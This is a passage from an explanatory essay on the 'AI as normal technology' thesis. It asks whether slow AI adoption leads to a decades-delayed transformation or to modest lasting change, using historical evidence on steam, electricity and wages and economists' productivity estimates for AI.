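# Where slow AI adoption leads: a transformation delayed by decades, or lasting but modest change

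## What the normal-technology view claims and what it leaves open

"AI as normal technology" is a thesis about how and how quickly artificial intelligence will change the economy and society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set it out in April 2025 in an essay of the same name for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that people should understand and govern AI like earlier general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computing, which spread across most of the economy and prompted further inventions. On this normal-technology view, AI's large effects will take decades to arrive. The best-known statement of the opposing view is *AI 2027*, a scenario of imminent superintelligence published two weeks before the essay.

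The "decades" estimate is about how fast AI will change the economy. Arguments about AI often confuse this with how capable the systems will become and how large their effect will be once people have finished putting them to use. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, and nearly all of their economic argument concerns speed. Their views on the size of the eventual effect are scattered across the essay, a set of slides, a later guide, and several talks and interviews, and do not amount to a forecast.

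### From a new method to an economic effect

The essay separates four things that "AI progress" tends to cover. Invention is developing new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is building products with those methods. Adoption is a person, team or firm deciding to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process by which a technology comes into regular productive use, including any changes to habits, organisations and laws that this requires. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan split diffusion into early and late parts and gave each stage an example, a measure of progress and a set of factors that slow it.

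| Stage | Example | Yardstick | What slows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps professionals | The gap between capability and reliability; the "last mile" of product work |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
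| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Limits on how fast AI methods improve matter least to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which depends mainly on delays in the later stages. AI researchers did neglect neural networks for decades while other ideas were in fashion, but Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods could improve at any speed.

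Products lag behind methods wherever mistakes have real consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. But this took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. Booking travel or answering customers is less dangerous than driving, but errors there still do enough harm to make learning on the job awkward. Much of what a firm knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm.

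In high-stakes settings, adoption can trail invention by a generation. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier catalogued about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on simple regression models. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic shows why caution persists. It seemed accurate when the company validated it internally, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was using a consequence of the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

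Outside such settings, habit slows adoption. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, which the Knight Institute essay translates into a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those figures are two years old and are a poor guide to current usage, but they still show that counting users can make a technology look far more embedded than counting hours does.

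Adaptation takes longest, and the main precedent is electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that the productivity benefits of electric power were still hard to see in the statistics nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they made changes that no improvement in the dynamo could replace: they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained.

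The same reasoning explains why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects from fast-improving AI. A drug trial takes time even if a highly capable AI designed the drug, and societies will not let developers experiment on people or economic policy at the speed of software. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) extend the point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. They argue that a system cannot remove external limits by improving its own design. They grant in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives.

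That concession has since become more prominent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes future effects unlike past ones. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a 60% chance of crossing the self-improvement threshold by 2028.

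The speed limits do not necessarily apply to misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their views on misuse rest on a separate argument about whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. Slow effects on jobs and output are therefore not evidence that misuse will come slowly.

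### Two endpoints and three measures of size

The endpoint is the cumulative effect of AI on output, work and institutions once adoption is largely complete. Slow diffusion is compatible with two very different endpoints. Under *delayed transformation*, AI changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but over several decades. Under *bounded change*, its cumulative effects stay modest however long one waits. Every brake in the table is consistent with both. Electricity transformed factories after long delays, but another technology could spread just as slowly and still have little effect.

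Whether a change is "modest" or "on the scale of the Industrial Revolution" depends on what is measured. There are at least three possible measures: the level of output, its growth rate, and the way a society organises work and power.

Economists call the first two level effects and growth effects. Suppose output without AI is *Y*₀(1 + *g*)<sup>*t*</sup>, where *g* is the annual growth rate and *t* is the number of years. A level effect multiplies that path by a fixed factor, 1 + *λ*, after which growth returns to *g*. A growth effect permanently replaces *g* with *g* + *δ*. The two are easy to confuse while the change is under way, because a level effect that arrives gradually also raises growth until it is complete.

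If an economy would grow at 2% a year without AI and grows at 3% with it, its output after twenty years is about 22% higher than it would have been. Those twenty years look the same whether the extra growth then stops or continues. If AI has done all it can by then, growth falls back to 2% and output stays about 22% above the path without AI permanently. If the extra point of growth is permanent, output is about 63% above that path after fifty years and more than two and a half times as high after a hundred.

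There is no such formula for work and power. They depend on what people do in their jobs, which occupations survive, who employs whom, and who gets to decide. These can shift a great deal while output hardly changes. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine the danger of a company whose AI agent controls almost every consumer device. That company would have extraordinary power even if it made no one richer.

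By Narayanan's account, the internet changed how people work much more than it changed how much they produce. In his World Bank slides, he observes that most knowledge work now passes through the internet, a prediction that would have sounded crazy at the beginning. Over a few decades, it decimated some professions and assisted people in the great majority of others. Yet he credits it with "small effects on productivity". He puts no number on "small", and the effect of a technology that touches nearly every job is hard to isolate, so the contrast is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

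The economist Paul Krugman's writing on productivity growth offers some support. He writes that the productivity boom driven by information technology in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. This fits a level effect, which raises growth for some years and then stops. Information technology covers much more than the internet, so this is only a related case. Krugman also cites the great productivity boom after the Second World War, which radical new technologies did not drive, so dramatic inventions are evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for fast growth.

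### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said about the endpoint

The ambiguity begins in the opening of the Knight Institute essay, where Narayanan and Kapoor give both electricity and the internet as examples of transformative technologies that still count as normal. If the internet affected productivity as little as Narayanan's slides suggest, the two examples suggest different endpoints for AI.

Narayanan's World Bank slides have the same tension. He summarises the outlook for labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." He first uses the internet to illustrate how generative AI might come to mediate most knowledge work, then turns to the Industrial Revolution. He predicts that most human tasks will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and controlling them, and notes that a "near-total redefinition of work has happened before".

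The two analogies match on the third measure of size, because the Industrial Revolution and the internet both changed what people do at work. They differ on output. The Industrial Revolution began the sustained rise in income per head that rich countries have had ever since, and nobody claims that the internet did the same. The slogan is consistent if "everything" means the content of jobs and "mostly the same" means that people still have jobs. But that reading leaves out how rich those people will be, which is most of the difference between delayed transformation and bounded change.

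In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor denied that "normal" means mundane or predictable, and said that their expectations for labour seem to lie at "the more aggressive end" of the range among economists who study the subject. People who take the thesis for scepticism about AI have misread it. But when the *AI 2027* team pressed them to describe 2035 or 2045, they refused. They said that the world of 2027 would look pretty much like that of 2025, and that writing scenarios beyond then is meaningful only to someone who already holds the superintelligence view. They also repeated the essay's statement that "we do not know" what follows the advanced-AI world it describes.

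Narayanan and Kapoor explain this reticence by arguing that social effects emerge from how people and technology interact, and have proved harder to foresee than capabilities. They cite a 2021 forecast for 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. It was remarkably accurate about the technology but, as he conceded, mostly failed to get even the direction of its social effects right. They add that human choices could produce radically different futures. These are fair reasons not to write a detailed story about 2045, but weaker reasons not to give a range for output or employment, which a finance ministry would want and economists routinely attempt for other technologies.

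The guide also gives the clearest evidence that the thesis doesn't specify a long-run outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the core of the thesis is a causal account of how AI affects society, rather than any particular effect AI might have. They call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology to those who share it. Rapid economic transformation within a few years would count heavily against the thesis, but neither an enormous boom in the 2040s nor a century of ordinary growth would.

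Narayanan has since spoken more plainly about scale. In the July 2026 keynote he called AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution" and said that the essay had acknowledged this prominently. But the essay's opening names electricity and the internet, and uses the Industrial Revolution to show how little anyone at its start could have foreseen. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that he agreed with him about speed but was not sure whether they agreed about scale. Mounk wondered whether companies built around AI from the start might avoid the slow reform of existing ones and replace much of the human judgement that firms rely on today. Narayanan replied that this was a key disagreement with many of his critics, who may accept his timescale but expect a larger transformation than he does.

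Together, these remarks lean towards delayed transformation, with a limit somewhere short of what those critics expect. But they are expectations, and the speed limits do not imply them. To derive them from the speed limits, Narayanan would need a further argument about what AI can eventually do and what people will still have to do themselves. He and Kapoor may give a fuller statement in the book they are developing from the essay. In the guide, they planned to finish it in late 2026 for publication in 2027, and *at a glance*, a list of their essays that runs to August 2026, still describes it as under way.

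Readers have supplied their own interpretations of what the normal-technology view leaves open. A reviewer for the legal-scholarship journal Jotwell admired the phrase "normal technology" and predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Thompson takes the thesis to mean that AI's effects will probably follow the pattern of earlier technologies, and he finds average GDP growth and unemployment under 5% consistent with it. Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still seems, in some senses, "pretty abnormal".

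Others have asked whether "normal" is a misnomer. Based on an interview, they understand Narayanan to foresee AI systems that could take over most of a chief executive's decisions in running a company. They find even the Industrial Revolution too small a comparison, because people could turn to mental work when machines replaced muscle, and it is unclear where they would turn next. One reply, based on the same interview, was that a collection of narrow tools might take over such decisions without anything close to general intelligence.

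## The case for a large transformation spread over decades

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to describing a large transformation in Part II of their Knight Institute essay, where they imagine a world with far more advanced AI than today's. In that world, machines do much of the physical and mental work that people do now. People spend a growing share of their time on what the essay calls AI control, which means specifying what AI systems should do, monitoring them, and correcting them when they go wrong. The essay compares this to the change in manual work since the Industrial Revolution. Most people worked with their hands before then, whereas many factory workers today watch over automated lines, program robots and step in when equipment fails.

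Part II is about the content of jobs, and it implies a large rise in output only if one person can supervise much more work than she could do alone. If an accountant oversees AI systems that together do the work of ten accountants, output per accountant rises tenfold. If checking the systems takes nearly as long as doing the work, her job has changed completely but she produces little more than before. Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how much more work one person could supervise than do alone.

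Narayanan was more concrete about companies in a conversation from the same month, Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, described a world in which human chief executives are in charge only on paper, because they have to let AI make the decisions to keep up with competitors who do the same. Narayanan replied that "we're definitely headed for that world", but was not sure that it posed a safety risk. He compared relying on AI to relying on the internet, without which no company could compete today. As companies hand over more to AI, he expects "economically transformative effects" and a drastically different world to arrive gradually over decades.

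He also questioned what it would mean for an AI system to be good at running a company. Companies succeed by having an edge over their rivals, and a system that every rival can copy gives nobody an edge. That argument is about which firms win, and it doesn't limit AI's total effect on the economy. If the same AI system lets every airline cut its costs, no airline gains on the others, but flights get cheaper and the economy produces more.

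Narayanan thinks a long transition is most likely because AI systems will have to learn much of their work on the job, but he conceded that a long transition is "not logically required". Cotra worried that AI companies would mainly use AI to speed up their own research, and turn to the rest of the economy only once they had a system that could learn new tasks from few examples. Most of the effect on the economy would then come late and quickly. Narayanan thought this unlikely, but agreed that if skills learned in games or simulations carried over well to open-ended real tasks, that would be evidence against his view.

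The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar position from economic history. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology, he compares the current AI boom with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. When enthusiasts said then that the internet had overturned the old rules, economists answered that steam, electricity and personal computers had each taken decades to have a wide effect, because firms had to reorganise their processes and build complementary capital. Hanson, an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 who says he believed the hype of that period, thinks those economists were basically right. He expects AI to take decades to have a noticeable effect on GDP growth or workforce participation.

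Hanson nevertheless thinks that transformative AI will probably come eventually, and calls future AIs humanity's "mind children". The history of steam and electricity supports his expectation of slow change, but neither technology could think, so his belief in an enormous endpoint has to rest on what AI itself will be able to do. He also warns that falling populations may pause innovation before transformative AI arrives, which means that a transformation that takes too long might never be completed.

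### How much steam and electricity added

The Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts put growth in British output per worker at 0.43% a year from 1770 to 1800, 0.31% from 1800 to 1830, and 0.92% from 1830 to 1860. In 1820, half a century after James Watt patented his improved steam engine, output per worker was only about 16% higher than in 1770. An economist with perfect data in 1820 could reasonably have concluded that the new machines would never have a large effect.

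Total output grew faster, at 1.2% a year in the first of these periods and 2.3% in the last, because the population was growing quickly. Crafts considers even the small gains per worker a good result, because before the Industrial Revolution, population growth on that scale would have been expected to cut real wages by about a quarter.

To isolate steam's part in this, Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting. The method divides growth in output per worker between growth in capital per worker and growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. Steam contributed in both ways. Firms installed more engines and railways per worker, and the engines and railways became more efficient. Steam's contribution to annual growth is roughly

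*s* × *k* + *w* × *a*

where *s* is the share of national income that steam capital earns, *k* is the growth of steam capital per worker, *w* is the weight of steam in total output, and *a* is TFP growth in steam itself. From 1850 to 1870, for example, stationary engines earned about 1.2% of national income and horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year. Installing more engines therefore added 0.012 × 5.2, or about 0.06 percentage points, to annual growth. Even rapid growth in the number of engines had little effect on the whole economy while engines remained a tiny part of it.

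Crafts later revised his figures for the years after 1850 upwards. Both sets, in percentage points of annual growth in output per worker, cover engines and railways together:

| Period | Crafts, 2003 | Crafts, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Compounding these rates gives a rise in output per worker of only about 1% by 1830, and of between 23% and 29% by 1910.

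Steam spread slowly because for a long time it was not much cheaper than the alternatives. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 by 1870. Water supplied as much power as steam in 1830, and steam overtook it only after engineers learned to build reliable high-pressure boilers, which used much less coal. Steam capacity then rose from 160,000 horsepower in 1830 to over two million in 1870. Even then, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of it, while farms and most services had hardly any.

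The estimates leave out spillovers, such as the gains from steadier power that let manufacturers cluster together. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850 but may have been much more important afterwards. Growth accounting also doesn't show how Britain would have grown without steam. Even so, the figures are a problem for anyone who uses steam to argue that AI will eventually have a huge effect. By the same method, information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added at its peak. Part of the gap comes from different ways of measuring prices, but few people would compare those years to the Industrial Revolution.

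The Industrial Revolution was transformative because one improvement kept leading to another. Crafts follows the historian Joel Mokyr in arguing that its key feature was that innovation did not run into diminishing returns. TFP growth rose to between 0.6% and 0.8% a year after 1830, which was unprecedented, and steam was only one of many sources. To match this, AI would have to not only automate today's tasks but also keep making further inventions possible long after firms had adopted it. Its effect would then be closer to a lasting increase in productivity growth than to a one-time increase in the level of productivity.

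Electricity had a shorter lag and a sharper effect. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used its history to explain why productivity growth could disappoint during a wave of inventions in microelectronics and communications. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Factories took roughly another two decades to become about half electric. TFP growth in American manufacturing accelerated by about five percentage points in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute this to a new kind of factory, built around electric power, that saved on fixed capital as well as labour.

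Crafts estimates that steam took about 80 years to have a major effect on productivity and electricity about 40, and considers information technology quick by comparison. If lags are getting shorter, AI's could last only one or two decades. Andrew McAfee, a management researcher whom Hanson quotes, expects generative AI to take effect faster than earlier general-purpose technologies because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that many firms have found it hard to get economic value from AI, and that doing so takes far more than easy access. Three technologies in two countries are weak evidence of a trend, but they make it risky to use steam's 80 years as a guide.

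### From annual growth to a transformation

Over long periods, small differences in annual growth become very large:

| Annual growth | After 30 years | After 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.9% | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 2% | 1.8 times | 7.2 times |
| 3% | 2.4 times | 19.2 times |

The first two rows are close to British growth per worker before and after 1830, and they differ by only half a percentage point, which ordinary good and bad years could hide for a long time. The third row is closer to the rate people in rich countries came to regard as normal in the twentieth century. On this measure, the Industrial Revolution began as a small acceleration and became a transformation because growth rose further and then stayed high.

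The same arithmetic shows roughly how much AI would have to add to growth for a delayed transformation. Suppose an economy would grow at 2% a year without AI. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, output is 5% higher than it would have been without AI after ten years, 16% higher after thirty, and 63% higher after a century. To double output relative to the path without AI, AI would have to add about 1.4 points a year for fifty years or 0.7 points a year for a hundred. Steam added about 0.4 points a year in its best two decades.

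These numbers are high, but they do not require explosive growth. An economy that grew at 3.4% a year instead of 2% would look healthy but not unrecognisable in any given year, and after half a century it would produce twice as much as it would have without AI. The difficult part is sustaining that growth because, as Crafts notes, a technology's contribution fades as people exhaust its uses. A century of faster growth would therefore need either a technology whose uses take unusually long to exhaust or a succession of new technologies.

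### Engels' pause

People who live only through the start of a century of growth may benefit little from it. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the first phase after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the misery of English workers while industrial wealth was growing rapidly.

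Allen explains both phases with a single model. New technology makes machines more worthwhile, so firms want more capital and its rate of return rises. He estimates that the return rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Saving in the model comes from property income, so profits limit how fast the country can build the new machines. Capital is scarce in the meantime, and its owners take most of the gains. Once investment has caught up with what the technology requires, wages start to rise in line with output. If this is right, wages stalled partly because profits had to fund industrialisation, and bad harvests and war with France were at most secondary causes.

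Crafts disputes how severe the pause was. He calculates that Allen's method should give a 39% rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840. Estimates of the rise in real wages over the same years run from 12% to 46.5%, depending on which wages and prices the researcher uses. He also finds no long-run fall in labour's share of national income, which was 61% in 1770 and 60% in 1860. He describes a shift from the old rich to the new rich, as profits rose from 17% of national income to 31%, mainly at the expense of land rents, which fell from 22% to under 9%.

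But even on Crafts's figures, output per worker rose by 44% between 1770 and 1840, while what an average worker's earnings could buy rose by only 27%. Labour's share held up because exports such as cotton cloth became much cheaper, so the same wages represented more of the country's output. Workers spent much of their money on other things, such as food, so the lower prices helped them less. AI could have a similar effect if it makes software, advice and entertainment very cheap while housing and care remain expensive.

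Some trades also fared very differently from the average. Crafts gives the example of the handloom weavers, who did well at first because machine spinning gave them plenty of cheap yarn. Their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then the power loom displaced them, and by 1850 only 43,000 were left. Their weekly money wage rose from 75 pence in 1770 to a peak of 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830, when a weaver who had entered the trade at twenty in 1805 would have been forty-five.

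The weavers show why an occupation's early years can be a poor guide to its prospects. Mechanisation helped them while machines did only the spinning, then ruined them once machines could weave too. New jobs were appearing elsewhere, with the lower middle class growing from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. But that did not mean a middle-aged weaver could get one of those jobs, and a transition lasting sixty years is longer than most careers.

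### Muscle, mind and what remains for people

Critics of the word "normal" raise the most serious objection to using the Industrial Revolution as a guide. Its machines replaced physical labor and left mental work to people, but AI may do the mental work too. People, or more often their children, moved into mental work during the Industrial Revolution, and the growing lower middle class of the 1840s was an early sign of this. AI may be able to do even the new mental work that people think of next.

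The analogy may also understate how much output could grow. However many machines Victorian Britain built, it still needed people to run them, keep the accounts and design new ones, and educating more people took years. A firm can copy an AI system far more quickly. If AI systems could do all of this work, growth would no longer depend on the supply of skilled people. It would still depend on them if some essential tasks had to stay human, a possibility that the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have modelled. AI could also weaken the control that business leaders have over their firms. A mill owner who bought a steam engine still decided what to make with it, but Cotra's chief executives have to follow their AI's decisions to stay in business, and could lose influence while keeping their titles.

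*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, similarly objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but says it does not follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. This objection counts against anyone who uses slow adoption as evidence of how much AI will eventually change, but less against the claim that adoption will be slow.

Defenders of the analogy reply that machines have redefined work before, including some mental work. The Computer History Museum's *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* lists occupations that have vanished or greatly shrunk and that few people now miss. Some were physical jobs, such as laundress and fire stoker, but telephone operators, punched-card operators and the women of the secretarial pool routed, encoded and transcribed information. Machines took over most of that work, and people found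 other things to do.

This is good evidence that a society can lose whole categories of office work without mass unemployment. It is weaker evidence about advanced AI, because the mental work that disappeared was mostly routine and people moved into less routine work. The reply holds for advanced AI only if people still have other work to move into.

Narayanan describes jobs as bundles of tasks and expects that, as AI takes over some tasks, employers will redefine jobs around whatever it can't yet do. His argument relies on what he calls the jagged frontier, meaning that AI systems tend to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. In the 2025 conversation, he suggested that new reasoning models were making the frontier more jagged, because they had improved most on problems with clear right answers. Cotra expected the frontier to become smooth eventually, and perhaps all at once, because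 the leading companies were trying to build a single system general enough to make new scientific discoveries. In that case, people would have much less time to redefine their jobs than in any earlier transition.

Even if the frontier stays jagged permanently, it is uncertain how many people the remaining work would require. If one accountant can supervise the work of ten, the economy needs only a tenth as many accountants unless it finds a use for ten times as much accounting. A higher ratio could make the world described in Part II richer, but keeping people employed there would depend more on new demand.

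## The case for modest lasting effects

A delayed transformation requires AI to keep adding to output for decades. The change would instead be modest if AI capabilities soon stopped improving, or if they kept improving but the improvements were worth little to the economy. It has become hard to argue that capabilities will soon stall, so the best case for modest change assumes that AI systems will keep getting better.

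The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) notes in his February slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on the company's own two-hour coding exam. Developers have since released more capable models, and nothing in this year's results suggests that progress is about to stop.

Some of the best-known scepticism still depends on AI having limited capabilities. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, thinks huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence. Acemoglu doubts that AGI is near because current models do badly on many aspects of real work, especially where human judgement matters most. He may be right, but every better model weakens his argument. An argument that holds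 even as models improve has to explain why better models might add little to output.

### 150 years of 2% growth

Jones's main historical evidence is that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, aeroplanes, antibiotics, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet all arrived during that time. Some of these inventions also automated parts of research by giving scientists better tools. Yet Jones, as quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, writes that "apparently none of these innovations changed the long-run growth rate".

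Computing is the best example. An ordinary desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, an improvement of about 40% a year for half a century, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Jones explains that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Computing also became so cheap that information technology's share of value added has stayed below 5% since 1985, even though computers are everywhere.

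The history of computing supports the case for modest change because slow technical progress can't explain the modest growth that followed. Hardware improved about as fast as anyone in 1970 could have hoped, yet economic growth stayed near 2%. If AI follows the same path, models could keep getting much better at what they already do well while everything else limits growth.

But on another reading of the record, Jones suggests, the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and AI may be the latest idea that lets the economy maintain 2% growth for a while longer. Research on innovation offers some support for this. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the number of researchers had grown exponentially while economic growth stayed constant or fell. If growth comes from new ideas, each researcher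 must be contributing less to it than before.

On that reading, AI could have a very large effect even if growth stays at 2%. Suppose growth would fall to 1% a year without AI, and AI keeps it at 2%. Output would be 64% higher than without AI after fifty years, and 2.7 times as high after a century, yet a chart of US income would show nothing unusual. Whether AI's lasting effect is modest therefore depends on a comparison with an economy that never had AI, which nobody can observe. The 150-year record is a good reason to doubt that growth will explode, but it doesn't show that any one technology added little.

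The productivity economist Syverson (2026) also emphasises that past general-purpose technologies sped up productivity growth. That is compatible with Jones's steady average if each acceleration faded. Productivity growth surged in American factories in the 1920s, and information technology brought another surge in the 1990s, but US labour productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year in the 2010s. Bounded change from AI would then mean one more temporary, fairly small acceleration.

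Jones calls "business as usual" a pessimistic but possible scenario, though he doesn't predict bounded change. He considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise growth, and he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Adding up the savings

We can't infer from history how small AI's acceleration would be. The most influential attempt to calculate it is Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. This product approximates the gain in TFP when the savings are small, by a result called Hulten's theorem.

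Acemoglu estimates that 20% of US labour tasks are exposed to AI, and that using AI would be profitable for 23% of those, so AI affects about 4.6% of tasks. Experiments with customer service agents and professional writers suggest that AI cuts labour costs by 27% on average. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so the overall saving is 14.4%. The gain in total factor productivity over ten years is then 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66%.

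Acemoglu thinks even this estimate may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, success depends on context and may have no clear measure. If AI saves only a quarter as much on those tasks, the ten-year gain falls to 0.53%. According to Lichtenberg, Acemoglu's estimate was still roughly 0.55% in June 2026.

These figures are for the next ten years, so they aren't estimates of the endpoint. Every number in the calculation can change as AI improves and gets cheaper. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where the cost of building a system often exceeded the benefit, and it may be a poor guide to language models. If using AI became profitable for every exposed task, the same calculation would give 2.9%. Acemoglu also leaves out revolutionary changes to science because he considers them unlikely within ten years. That is reasonable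 for a ten-year forecast, but those changes could matter most over fifty years.

Other economists get much higher numbers even for one decade. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, compare AI with past technological revolutions and estimate that it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which would make productivity 8% to 14% higher after ten years. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper that builds its estimate from individual tasks as Acemoglu does, gives 0.25 to 0.6 points of annual TFP growth. Haskel and Corrado cite a review in which estimates for annual labour productivity growth range from 0.12 to 3.5 points. Because the ten-year estimates differ so much, the low ones are a weak basis for a claim about the rest of the century.

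### A projection to 2075

Few projections cover the period that matters here. The most detailed is from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, uses Acemoglu's method but lets AI's reach and savings grow over time:

| | Acemoglu | Arnon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 20% | 40% |
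| Share that AI actually affects | 4.6% | Just under 10%, rising to about 15% over two decades |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 25%, rising to 40% over the coming decades |
| Gain in TFP | 0.66% after ten years | 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055, 3.7% by 2075 |

Arnon's exposed share is twice Acemoglu's, mainly because Arnon includes tasks that AI could do 50% to 90% of. When he also gives some weight to tasks that AI could do less than half of, the gain by 2075 rises only to 4.4%.

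In this projection, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.18 in 2030 and a peak of about 0.2 in 2032. The boost then fades because adoption slows. At any time, the gain so far is roughly

*G* × *A*

where *G* is the gain once firms have adopted AI wherever it pays, and *A* is the share of that adoption that has already happened. If *G* is 3%, a year in which *A* rises by five percentage points adds 0.15 points to growth. Once *A* stops rising, AI adds nothing more to growth, however heavily people use it, so this is a level effect.

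Improvements in AI raise *G*, within the limits Arnon sets, and so slow the fade. At his later values, AI affects 15% of the economy and cuts labour costs there by 40%. If labour is a little over half of total costs, as in Acemoglu's figures, *G* is about 3%.

A small boost to growth remains after adoption is complete. The sectors most exposed to AI, such as software and professional services, tend to have faster productivity growth for reasons other than AI. AI makes those sectors a larger part of the economy, which raises the average growth rate by just under 0.04 percentage points. This accounts for nearly all of the gain between 2055 and 2075. Although it is technically a growth effect, another century of it would add only about 4% to output.

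Much better AI could raise these numbers a lot without producing a transformation. If AI did all of the exposed work, which is 40% of the economy, and cut its labour cost to zero, the same formula would give a gain of about 21%. Spread over fifty years, that is roughly 0.4 percentage points of growth a year, about what steam added in its best two decades. This is a rough estimate because the formula is reliable only for small savings. The true figure would depend on how easily people could substitute the cheaper work for everything else.

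The projection's most important weakness is that Arnon leaves out new products, new kinds of work and AI's effect on innovation. Because the list of tasks is largely fixed, the boost has to fade once firms have automated those worth automating. The projection shows how bounded change would unfold if AI mainly made existing work cheaper, but it can't show that AI's effects will be limited to that.

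Another long-run estimate is much higher. In an abstract for a talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, Jonathan Haskel concludes from investment in software, data and other intangible assets that AI could add as much as one percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States, and about 0.3 points in Europe. If the American figure lasted for fifty years, output per hour would be more than 60% higher than without AI. Long-run estimates therefore depend far more on whether they start from a list of tasks or a trend in investment than on Arnon's exact exposure figures.

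### When competition absorbs the gains

Higher productivity doesn't always give people more of what they want. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition in law and scientific research is so strong that productivity gains escalate arms races without ultimately benefiting society. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made efficient, while the bottlenecks remain.

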